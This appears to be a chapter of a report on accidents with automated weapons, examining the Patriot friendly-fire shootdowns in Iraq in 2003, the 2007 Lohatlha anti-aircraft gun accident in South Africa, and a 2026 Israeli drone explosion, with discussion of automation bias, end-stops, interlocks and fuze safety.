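Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of attacking something it should not. If the drones fail independently of one another, about one fails on an average day. Now suppose they all share a flaw, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers it, perhaps a new type of enemy radar signal. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 drones fail together about once every 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

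| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a day passes without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on the worst possible day that is at all likely within ten years | A handful | 1,000 |
| Chance that a whole year passes without a failure | Practically nil | 69% |

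The last row is the most worrying. The army would notice the independent failures within days and could ground or repair the drones. The shared flaw would more likely than not stay hidden for a year, and a commander comparing the two fleets after that time would probably prefer the fleet with the shared flaw, even though it might attack everything at once.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Drones in different valleys do not all encounter the same radar signal on the same day, and an army may own several models with different software. Soldiers can share a mistake too, for example when headquarters sends everyone the wrong map. Identical software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can fix every copy with one update.

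This arithmetic does not support the claim that unintended injury will come before deliberate harm. If failures were independent, the first accident would probably come within a day or two, but with the shared flaw the average wait would be 1,000 days. The arithmetic does support concern about the size of an accident, because a weapon with a good average record could still have one catastrophic day, and its earlier record would give little warning.

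### The case against

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives the most reassuring assessment. It examined common concerns about military AI and judged the real risk from them to be low, mainly because no weapon acts alone. Before a weapon fires, planners have chosen the area, intelligence officers have studied who lives there, and a commander has set the rules. In Afghanistan, international forces changed their guidance, planning and training so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the civilian casualties those forces caused fell over time. An army could limit the harm from a drone's errors in much the same way.

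Lewis examined the concerns that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell civilians from fighters. Only the last has much to do with accidents, so his argument is not a serious objection here. His answer to that concern was also conditional, since he said armies should certify a weapon only for settings in which it can make the distinction. Some of his reassurance relied on estimates from 2018, most of which placed human-level AI many decades away, and is now less convincing.

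Lewis lists mistaken attacks on civilians and friendly troops among the "serious and immediate" risks of military AI, so the word "low" in the study is not evidence against the accident argument. He worried that the public debate was distracting people from these risks, and compared it to safety at the oil company BP. A new chief executive there had made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking, and three years later the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

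Ronald Arkin's argument is a better objection because it starts from how soldiers really behave. As Horowitz (2016) summarises it in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, soldiers kill people unnecessarily out of rage, revenge and exhaustion. A machine does not tire and presumably feels no emotion, so it should shoot more accurately and follow its programming exactly. It would be unfair to count the machine's accidents without also counting the killings it prevented. Similarly, self-driving cars could cause many crashes and still save lives, since human drivers in the United States were killing more than 30,000 people a year when Scharre wrote.

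Arkin could be right about this, at least for some weapons in some places, and both claims could still be true. If machines eliminate crimes committed in anger, the remaining wrongful deaths will come from accidents and from crimes that people order. Accidents might then make up a larger share of a smaller total. Following its programming exactly doesn't make a machine safer when the programming is faulty, as when a munition misidentifies a combine harvester as a tank.

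The best reason to doubt the frequency claim is that armies do not want weapons that hit their own side. Horowitz thinks they are unlikely to field weapons they cannot predict, because such weapons would be worse at accomplishing missions. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* adds that machines could kill friendly troops much faster than anyone could react, which gives armies a reason to keep a person involved in the decision. General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the American military, told Congress in 2017 that he was "an advocate of keeping that restriction". An article from NDU Press (2017) describes American safety reviews that cover every weapon, autonomous or not. Soldiers also influence which weapons get used, and Lewis reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan they sometimes left new equipment unused and chose less capable systems they knew.

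These pressures should make accidents rarer as a weapon matures, because the army can fix the faults behind each accident. Nothing comparable restrains a government that wants to kill its own citizens. Accidents might therefore come first but later become less common than deliberate misuse. That would support the claim about timing but not the one about frequency.

The pressures on armed forces to prevent accidents may be limited. The Pentagon continued with the Osprey after 30 deaths. Scharre argues in a 2021 article that armed forces regard deaths in training and testing as tragic but unavoidable, and do not expect to operate without accidents. They also have the most reason to protect their own troops. Horowitz points out that a Harpy will destroy a radar even if it is on top of a school. The army that launched the Harpy would lose no soldiers and might never learn who was in the building.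 A militia with cheap drones may have no one responsible for safety.

### What would settle it

A single early accident proves little about whether unintended injury usually comes before deliberate harm. To test that claim, someone would have to list every type of autonomous weapon and find the dates of each type's first unintended and first intended injuries. The records would need to start with the first live trial, since records that began with the first battle would leave out injuries to testers. The claim would be right if accidents came first for most types.

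Even if autonomous weapons clearly caused accidental injuries before deliberate harm, that would not show that autonomy was to blame. Ordinary guns and aircraft also injure people in trials, so autonomous weapons need to be compared with similar weapons that a person controls. If remotely piloted drones hurt their testers just as early and as often, the accidents reflect a risk of new weapons in general.

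Testing the frequency claim requires counts of victims over the same period, divided into accidents, deliberate misuse and lawful attacks on the enemy. It also requires a measure of use, such as hours in automatic mode, because an unsafe weapon will cause few accidents if it is rarely switched on. The claim would be right if accidents kept injuring more people than misuse did, even as the weapons spread to more governments and armed groups. But these totals could change suddenly, because one massacre, or one flaw shared across a large fleet, might harm more people than decades of small accidents.

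An army can compile such records if it wants to. Lewis describes how analysts reviewed several hundred incidents in Afghanistan to find out what had led to civilian casualties. Among other things, they found that drones were more likely to cause them there than crewed aircraft. Such a review requires access to the army's files and, for autonomous weapons, proof of who or what chose the target. Reports of deliberate drone killings in Libya and Ukraine, for instance, are relevant to either claim only if the drones chose their own targets.

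Governments will not always report accidental deaths honestly. An army will usually investigate friendly fire because it has to explain its soldiers' deaths to their families, but it may never count the civilians its drones kill by mistake, which would make accidents look rarer than they are. It also has a motive to describe a massacre as a malfunction, which would make accidents look more common than they are.

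## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, Iraq 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The shootdowns are now among the best-documented accidents with an automatic weapon, because the victims were British and American and their governments had to explain the deaths. The full American reports are classified, so the record still has gaps.

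### How a Patriot battery picks its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch screens. The radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer compares the object's path, or "track", with stored criteria, including how the object is flying and whether it answers identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The computer then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile (a rocket that arcs up and falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on a radar's signal).

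According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Patriot operators see icons for friend, foe or unknown moving across a digital map. They never see the object itself, so an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile also appears to them as a missile.

Each battery reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force has overall control of their fire. But at the start of the war, a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission.

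John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator in the loop must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode, an operator on the loop can veto one. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Once Patriot is in automatic mode, the crew has few chances to influence what the computer does next. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among fighters, bombers and transports from all sides, so a wrong identification is much more likely.

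When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to take part in each step of an interception. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was pleased with automatic mode and kept using it. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and unsuccessfully urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious.

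### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) describes the British inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when an icon appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and got no reply. They launched, as the rules for self-defence allowed.

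The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. A Tornado descending towards the airfield met these criteria, so the shootdown was an accident even though the weapon did not malfunction.

However, the Tornado's transponder failed to answer in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. The inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the attack. The most likely cause was a failed power supply. The ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

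All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Investigators thought this made the accident more likely. The missing codes may not have mattered much, since a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the computer was in control. With more information about the aircraft in the area, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly one with a broken transponder.

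Sources disagree on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) put it at under ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, but the two sources may have measured from different moments. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the icon had been right, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

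US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the computer's criteria, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. The longer list is more useful for prevention. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis on the Tornado, criticises investigations that stop at a failed part or an operator's error, because they rarely find out why the operator's decision seemed reasonable at the time.

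### The F-16 that fired first

The day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. Fox News, citing Central Command, reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.

The pilot apparently believed the radar belonged to an Iraqi anti-aircraft battery. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing". Aircrews were already nervous about Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on crews who had to swerve, drop chaff to confuse the radar and frantically call for someone to break the lock when a Patriot targeted them.

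It is less clear how the battery's computer classified the F-16, or whether its IFF had failed. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the screens to stop a launch. StrategyPage gave no source, and the official accounts do not mention this.

The F-16's pilot chose the target and fired the missile himself, and still hit his own side.

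### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, near Karbala as he was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, White had written that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a missile was launched.

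According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told battalion headquarters, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the other units more confident that the jet was a missile.

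According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. Ding found in *Machine Failing* (2024) that this could happen when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. Agreement among three groups of soldiers would normally be good evidence, but much less so if their radars were together causing the error. IFF was little help either, because the operators would have expected no reply from a real ballistic missile.

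The tactical director at headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile but detected White's aircraft instead.

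In Central Command's simpler version, headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more specific, and his team had read the investigators' files, but he published it 14 years after the event. If he is right, nobody decided to fire, and the standby procedure adopted in response to the first accident contributed to the second by turning an order that sounded like preparation into an order to attack.

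An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight, and he doubted the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command announced it would not discipline anyone. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone disciplined.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

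American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths.

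Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriots shot down one in every 20,500. Even at that rate, friendly fire made up a large share of Patriot engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. For friendly fire to make up only one engagement in a hundred, with the same nine enemy missiles, Patriots could have shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties.

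The rate per sortie is rough because some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the coalition's roughly 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could be expected to kill someone.

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews thought they were firing at missiles, because the computer had labelled both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles. A rule against firing at aircraft would therefore not have saved either aircraft.

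These accidents support the claim that unintended injury is more frequent than deliberate harm, but only for this kind of weapon. Patriot's intended targets in Iraq carried no people, so anyone it hit in the air was an accidental victim. The result could be very different for a weapon meant to kill soldiers.

### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot operators vigilant. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent months reading the investigators' files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

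The shootdowns have been traced to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether they could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers never fully fixed the problem, and the warnings did not reach the crews. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key posts and trained them mostly in set routines. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

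The result was automation bias. In Hawley's account, operators watch the machine less carefully and tend to do what it recommends when they have to decide. They need not be lazy for this to happen, since an operator who checks a hundred classifications and finds them all correct reasonably learns that checking is a waste of effort. Crews would stay much more alert if the machine made mistakes every day.

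Watching for something that almost never happens is also tiring, and few people can do it well for long. Hawley adds that operators who no longer do the work themselves lose track of the situation. They notice problems later and need time to understand them before acting, and a Patriot crew may not have that time. Operators' skills also fade. Simulators help, but the situations that most need a skilled person are the hardest to simulate.

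Making the machine more reliable can therefore make its operators a worse safeguard. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground", where a system works well enough that its operators stop paying attention but still needs them. He considers an automatic weapon with a badly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automatic. American rules have long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody has clearly defined it, and in his experience it can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

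Automation bias probably explains less about the Tornado shootdown than this suggests. The Patriot crew had an icon showing an attack, no IFF reply and almost no outside information. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the icon against. The Defense Science Board gave more weight to such problems. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed this. It also found that air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".

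The board's third complaint, which was closer to Hawley's, was that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators trusted the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement. Hawley agreed, but he also thinks people are very bad at supervising automatic systems, so giving them a veto is not enough. They also need time, independent information and enough expertise to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Still, he does not want crews to distrust the system completely, because operators who held it back during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

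Hawley has a personal stake in how the shootdowns are explained, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode 11 years earlier. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is more modest about his field, which he thinks can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often.

### What changed and what did not

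After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again during the war. The restriction prevented more friendly fire, but it would also have made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, there were no more to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

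The British response focused on the IFF transponder. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the crew of every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations.

The American changes to Patriot went further. The Army revised the software, added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a larger command team at battalion level, because it had accepted that two people in a van were not enough. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

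When soldiers tested the new software and command team in 2006, simulated friendly fire was still common. The soldiers had not been trained well enough, and an Army evaluation concluded that operating the new version required more training than the Army's standard provided. The request to release the software mostly did not address the training problem.

Ten years later, Hawley still saw similar incidents in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script. Training courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became highly skilled at operating Patriot. He also blamed the way the Pentagon buys weapons, because most testing with real users comes near the end of development, when it is too late or too expensive to make major design changes.

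Friendly air defences still shoot down American aircraft. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Toropin does not name the Kuwaiti weapon, so the F-15E losses cannot be attributed to Patriot. In December 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call such attacks "Incorrect Targeting".

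## Weapons that killed their own soldiers, South Africa 2007 and Gaza 2026

The Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft because their computers had classified the aircraft as missiles. A weapon can also kill the soldiers who operate it without classifying anything, as a South African anti-aircraft gun did in 2007 and an Israeli explosive drone did in 2026. Journalists described the 2007 accident as a robot turning on its crew, which makes it look like early evidence about autonomous weapons.

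### Two seconds at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, South African gunners lined up eight anti-aircraft guns at the army's Lohatlha training centre in the Northern Cape. It was their first day using live ammunition in the exercise. The guns were Oerlikon GDF Mk 5s, twin-barrelled 35 mm cannon each weighing more than six tonnes. They stood 20 metres apart and faced north, towards ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

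The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to South Africa's National Assembly (2007) four days later. The gun has two modes. In electric mode it can turn freely within boundaries set in a computer. In manual mode the crew aims it and then clamps the barrels so they cannot move sideways. That day the crews had set all eight guns to manual.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which was normal practice. The repaired gun then swung left until it pointed along the line. One barrel fired 15 to 20 shells, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

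Lekota told Parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. The written version, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), gives "under a second". Both times are too short if the number of shells is correct. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shells would take about two seconds. A safety officer still could not have reached the gun in that time, so only something already fitted to it could have stopped the burst.

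### The "robot cannon"

The first press report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), gave a very different account, in which an officer tried to shut the gun down but could not "because the computer gremlin had taken over".

| | Press report, 13 October | Minister's account, 16 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shells fired | Hundreds, until two 250-round magazines were empty | 15 to 20, from one barrel; a magazine holds 137 |
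| Movement | Wild swings through 360 degrees | One swing to the left |
| Cause | A jam, exploding ammunition, then the computer | Still under investigation |

The software theory came mainly from Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s. Young told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. He said the testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun swinging, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had not designed the gun for fully automatic control and had warned against it, but that South Africa had automated the guns anyway.

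Foreign technology sites gave more dramatic accounts. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) stated that the gun had been under fully automatic control, two days after Lekota had told Parliament it was on manual. Boing Boing (2007) quoted a Wired blog's line that such machines occasionally "start firing mysteriously on their own". The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) repeated the minister's description of a short burst, but added that it ended because the gun ran out of ammunition.

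### What the inquiry found

Lekota announced on 25 January 2008 that the board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, as Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). On gun 124, the connection between the "hand-motor actuator" selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and according to Lekota the manufacturer had never told South Africa about it.

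Judging only by its name, the lever selects whether a hand wheel or a motor turns the gun. If so, a gun with a broken connection might stay coupled to its motor while the lever was at manual, which would explain how it could swing round by itself.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. The mechanical explanation is much better supported than the software one. Broken pins in one gun out of five are physical evidence, whereas the software explanation was based on Young's memories of trials a decade earlier, and Young raised it only as something for the board to check.

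Still, the findings Lekota announced leave a lot out. A broken connection could let the gun turn, but it does not explain why the gun fired. Lekota's written statement suggests that the crew had resumed firing when the gun swung, so the gunner may have been firing at the targets as the barrels moved off them. If a motor turned the gun, something must have switched it on, possibly a fault in the electronics.

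The ministry withheld the full report, so outsiders could not check the board's reasoning. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) quotes an opposition MP, Pieter Groenewald, as saying the minister was creating the impression that he had something to hide. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete but did not release it then, and Groenewald demanded it again in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. Engineers saw some of the work in November 2008, when Kirsten (2008) presented a poster on the investigation, *Accident investigation*, at a conference in Pretoria.

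Whether procedures were followed remains in dispute. After the findings came out, Young still thought there had been negligence, because apparently nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc. Groenewald assumed that the gun did have fixed safety pins limiting its arc, and wanted to know why they had not worked. The board's verdict of "no negligence" is much harder to accept if the stops were missing than if they failed. The layout also made things worse, because the instructors had put the guns close together in a straight line, where one gun pointing the wrong way could hit the crews of all the others.

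Most likely, a pin broke, the gun turned and nothing was in place to stop it. Software was probably not the main cause.

The broken pins were a hazard long before they contributed to an accident. Two days before the accident, another battery had done the same exercise, and each of its eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds without trouble. If the ten broken pins had already sheared by then and were scattered at random among the 48 guns, there was an 87 per cent chance that at least one of those eight guns had a broken pin. A few thousand rounds without an accident were therefore poor evidence that the guns were sound.

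The army stopped firing all its 35 mm guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board recommended inspecting and redesigning the guns, then testing them again before the army accepted them back. Army Technology reports that South Africa later ordered spare parts for the guns, so it did not scrap them.

### The drone on the canopy

On 25 September 2026, the Israeli military announced that one of its own drones had killed two reservists, Nadav Kali, 24, and Ofek Moalem, 23, at an outpost in northern Gaza. The drone was an Atalef ("bat"), which destroys itself when it strikes a target. It carries about two kilograms of explosive, according to Walla's *שני לוחמי מילואים נהרגו מפיצוץ רחפן צה"לי ברצועת עזה*. Kali and Moalem were trained operators who flew the drone by remote control and watched through its camera.

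The soldiers had already sent one drone to its target that day. According to the first official account, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Two IDF soldiers killed after Israeli drone explodes inside Gaza Strip outpost*, a second drone crashed inside the outpost and exploded when the two men went to look at it.

Army radio reported a fuller version two days later. *They tried to move it to safety* (Israel National News, 2026) dates the explosion to the Thursday and reports the assessment that the drone hit something as it took off, possibly an electric cable or a pole. The operators heard a noise and lost the camera picture. They switched off the remote control, which should have prevented the charge from exploding. But the drone had landed on a canopy near other soldiers, so they decided to carry it out of the outpost, and nobody called a bomb disposal team. The drone exploded while they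 were carrying it.

The army already knew that fallen Atalefs were dangerous. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12 that drones of this type had failed to detonate at least seven times, and that three more had exploded in 2025 while soldiers were examining them. After investigating, the army's specialist engineering unit, Yahalom, issued guidelines instructing soldiers to call bomb disposal rather than approach or move a fallen drone.

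It is unclear whether Kali and Moalem knew about the guidelines. Following them would have meant leaving a live charge above other soldiers until the outpost was empty or help arrived. That would have been safer, but the two men had just done what was supposed to make the drone harmless. UNIDIR had warned that people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. A safety switch that doesn't always work can be worse than none if soldiers pick up the drone because they trust the switch.

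The military first grounded all its attack drones, including those that drop munitions, for 48 hours. On 27 September, before it had explained the explosion, it extended the ban to 4 October, as Ben Kimon reported in *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists* (2026). An expert team under a brigadier general was looking for a technical fault. It was also considering electronic interference by Hamas, which the military thought unlikely because it had no sign that Hamas could do this. Subject to a further assessment, units that had taken certain required steps and reported on them would be able to fly again on 4 October.

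### Stops and interlocks

The simplest protection against a gun that turns the wrong way is an end-stop, a solid block that stops the mount at the edge of its permitted arc. It works whether a motor, a software error, a broken pin or a careless soldier turns the gun. The Oerlikon's computerised boundaries did not help at Lohatlha because they applied only in electric mode. In manual mode the crews relied on the clamp, and Lekota did not explain why it failed to hold or whether the technicians had released it for the repair.

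The nearest crew was at a right angle to the direction of fire, so even an imprecise end-stop that let the gun turn 45 degrees would have kept the burst well clear of them. The stop would have needed to be strong, though, as the testers with the rope and poles found out. Crews also have to check that the stops are set correctly. A US Army manual on weapon mounts, hosted by Barton Community College, tells soldiers to check the left and right limits every time they remove and remount a gun, and warns that firing outside them can kill.

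An interlock prevents one action unless some other condition holds. A microwave oven has one that stops it running with the door open. On a gun, a switch can cut the firing circuit whenever the barrels point outside the safe arc. Young said that the Oerlikon's end-stops would similarly have disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems, as well as blocking the swing. Making the interlock a separate device is safer because it still works if the stop breaks.

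Two British soldiers died in a Challenger 2 tank in June 2017, partly because the tank's gun had no interlock to stop it firing without its bolt vent axial assembly, a part that helps to seal in the hot gas from the shot. The coroner found that this risk had not been adequately assessed during the gun's manufacture, according to *Two Soldiers Killed And Two Injured During Incident* by Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that represented the two survivors. Britain's safety regulator later authorised a formal censure of the Ministry of Defence and, Forces News reports, the prosecution of the contractor responsible for the tank's safety case, the document that argues why a system is safe enough to use.

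A strong end-stop would have mattered most at Lohatlha because it would have saved the crews whatever the cause of the accident, while better pins would have helped only if the board had identified that cause correctly.

### Fuzes

The fuze, not an end-stop, makes a drone full of explosive safe to carry. It keeps the warhead from exploding until it should, and then sets it off.

In a common mechanical design, a small, sensitive detonator sits out of line with the main charge, so the charge should not explode even if the detonator does. To arm the fuze, a mechanism moves the detonator into line, and two locks hold that mechanism in place until launch. In many artillery shells, the acceleration of firing releases one lock and the shell's spin releases the other. A fall from a lorry may jolt a shell hard, but it will not spin the shell hundreds of times a second, so the second lock should hold.

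The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. At least one must depend on something that happens only after the launch has begun. The fuze must also stay unarmed until the weapon is a safe distance from the people who launched it. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, the chance that the safety features fail and the fuze arms or explodes must be no more than one in a million.

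Two fairly ordinary locks can meet the standard of one failure in a million if they are independent. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. But if damp gets into a circuit that controls both locks in one fuze out of 10,000 and releases them together, the design is at least a hundred times more dangerous than the standard allows, and improving either lock separately will barely help.

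Small drones are hard to protect in this way. They take off gently and do not spin, so their fuzes have to detect a real launch by other signs, such as sustained airspeed or a minimum distance flown. Cheap drones also tend to crash on take-off, close to their operators.

The safety mechanism described in the Atalef reports depends on the remote control being off. Unlike a launch condition, it does not depend on how far the drone has flown. It is unclear what other safety features the drone has. If it did hit a cable on take-off, a working fuze that stayed locked for the first hundred metres of flight would still have been locked when the drone lay on the canopy. Kali and Moalem should not have had to carry the drone out, but with such a fuze they could probably have done so safely.

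A distance lock would help less with the seven Atalefs that failed to detonate. If those drones flew to their targets, their fuzes may have armed correctly and then failed to fire, leaving live charges on the ground. Designers can make a fuze lock itself again or drain its battery after a set time, but a crash may break that mechanism too. Although engineers generally prefer a safer design to a written rule, armies therefore still need the rule against touching fallen drones.

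### Accidents without a target

The gun in South Africa was in manual mode and the drone in Gaza had a pilot. Neither weapon selected a target, so neither was working as an autonomous weapon under the American or ICRC definition, and the accidents are not evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Requiring a person to approve each attack would not have saved anyone, because neither weapon was being used to attack the people it killed.

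The two accidents are also weak evidence that a new weapon hurts people by accident in its first years. South Africa had commissioned its guns in 1991, 16 years before the accident, and Israel had used the Atalef since the start of the war in Gaza.

South Africa has fought no air war since 1991, so the nine soldiers at Lohatlha may be the only people its Mk 5 guns have killed. The Atalef has been used on several fronts for years and has presumably killed far more intended targets than Israeli soldiers. Whether accidental or deliberate harm was more common depended on how much fighting each army did, so the comparison is little evidence of how safe either design is.

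Both cases are useful mainly as a baseline for autonomous weapons, which also have gearboxes, motors, explosives and fuzes. Of the 474 Israeli soldiers killed in the Gaza Strip during the war, 82 (about 17 per cent) died in operational accidents, according to Israel National News.

Autonomy could still make this kind of accident harder to prevent. A gun that finds its own targets has to be free to turn, so its crew cannot clamp it and must depend on end-stops and interlocks. A loitering munition that flies without a pilot may come down among friendly soldiers when nobody is watching its camera, and whoever finds it may not know whether its fuze has armed.

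## A US cruiser shoots down a US jet, Red Sea 2024

In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg aimed at two American jets over the Red Sea, and the captain decided to fire. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed. At Lohatlha and in Gaza, by contrast, nobody had aimed at the soldiers who died. People who want a human in the loop hope that person will catch the machine's mistakes, and the Gettysburg's crew had several chances to do so.

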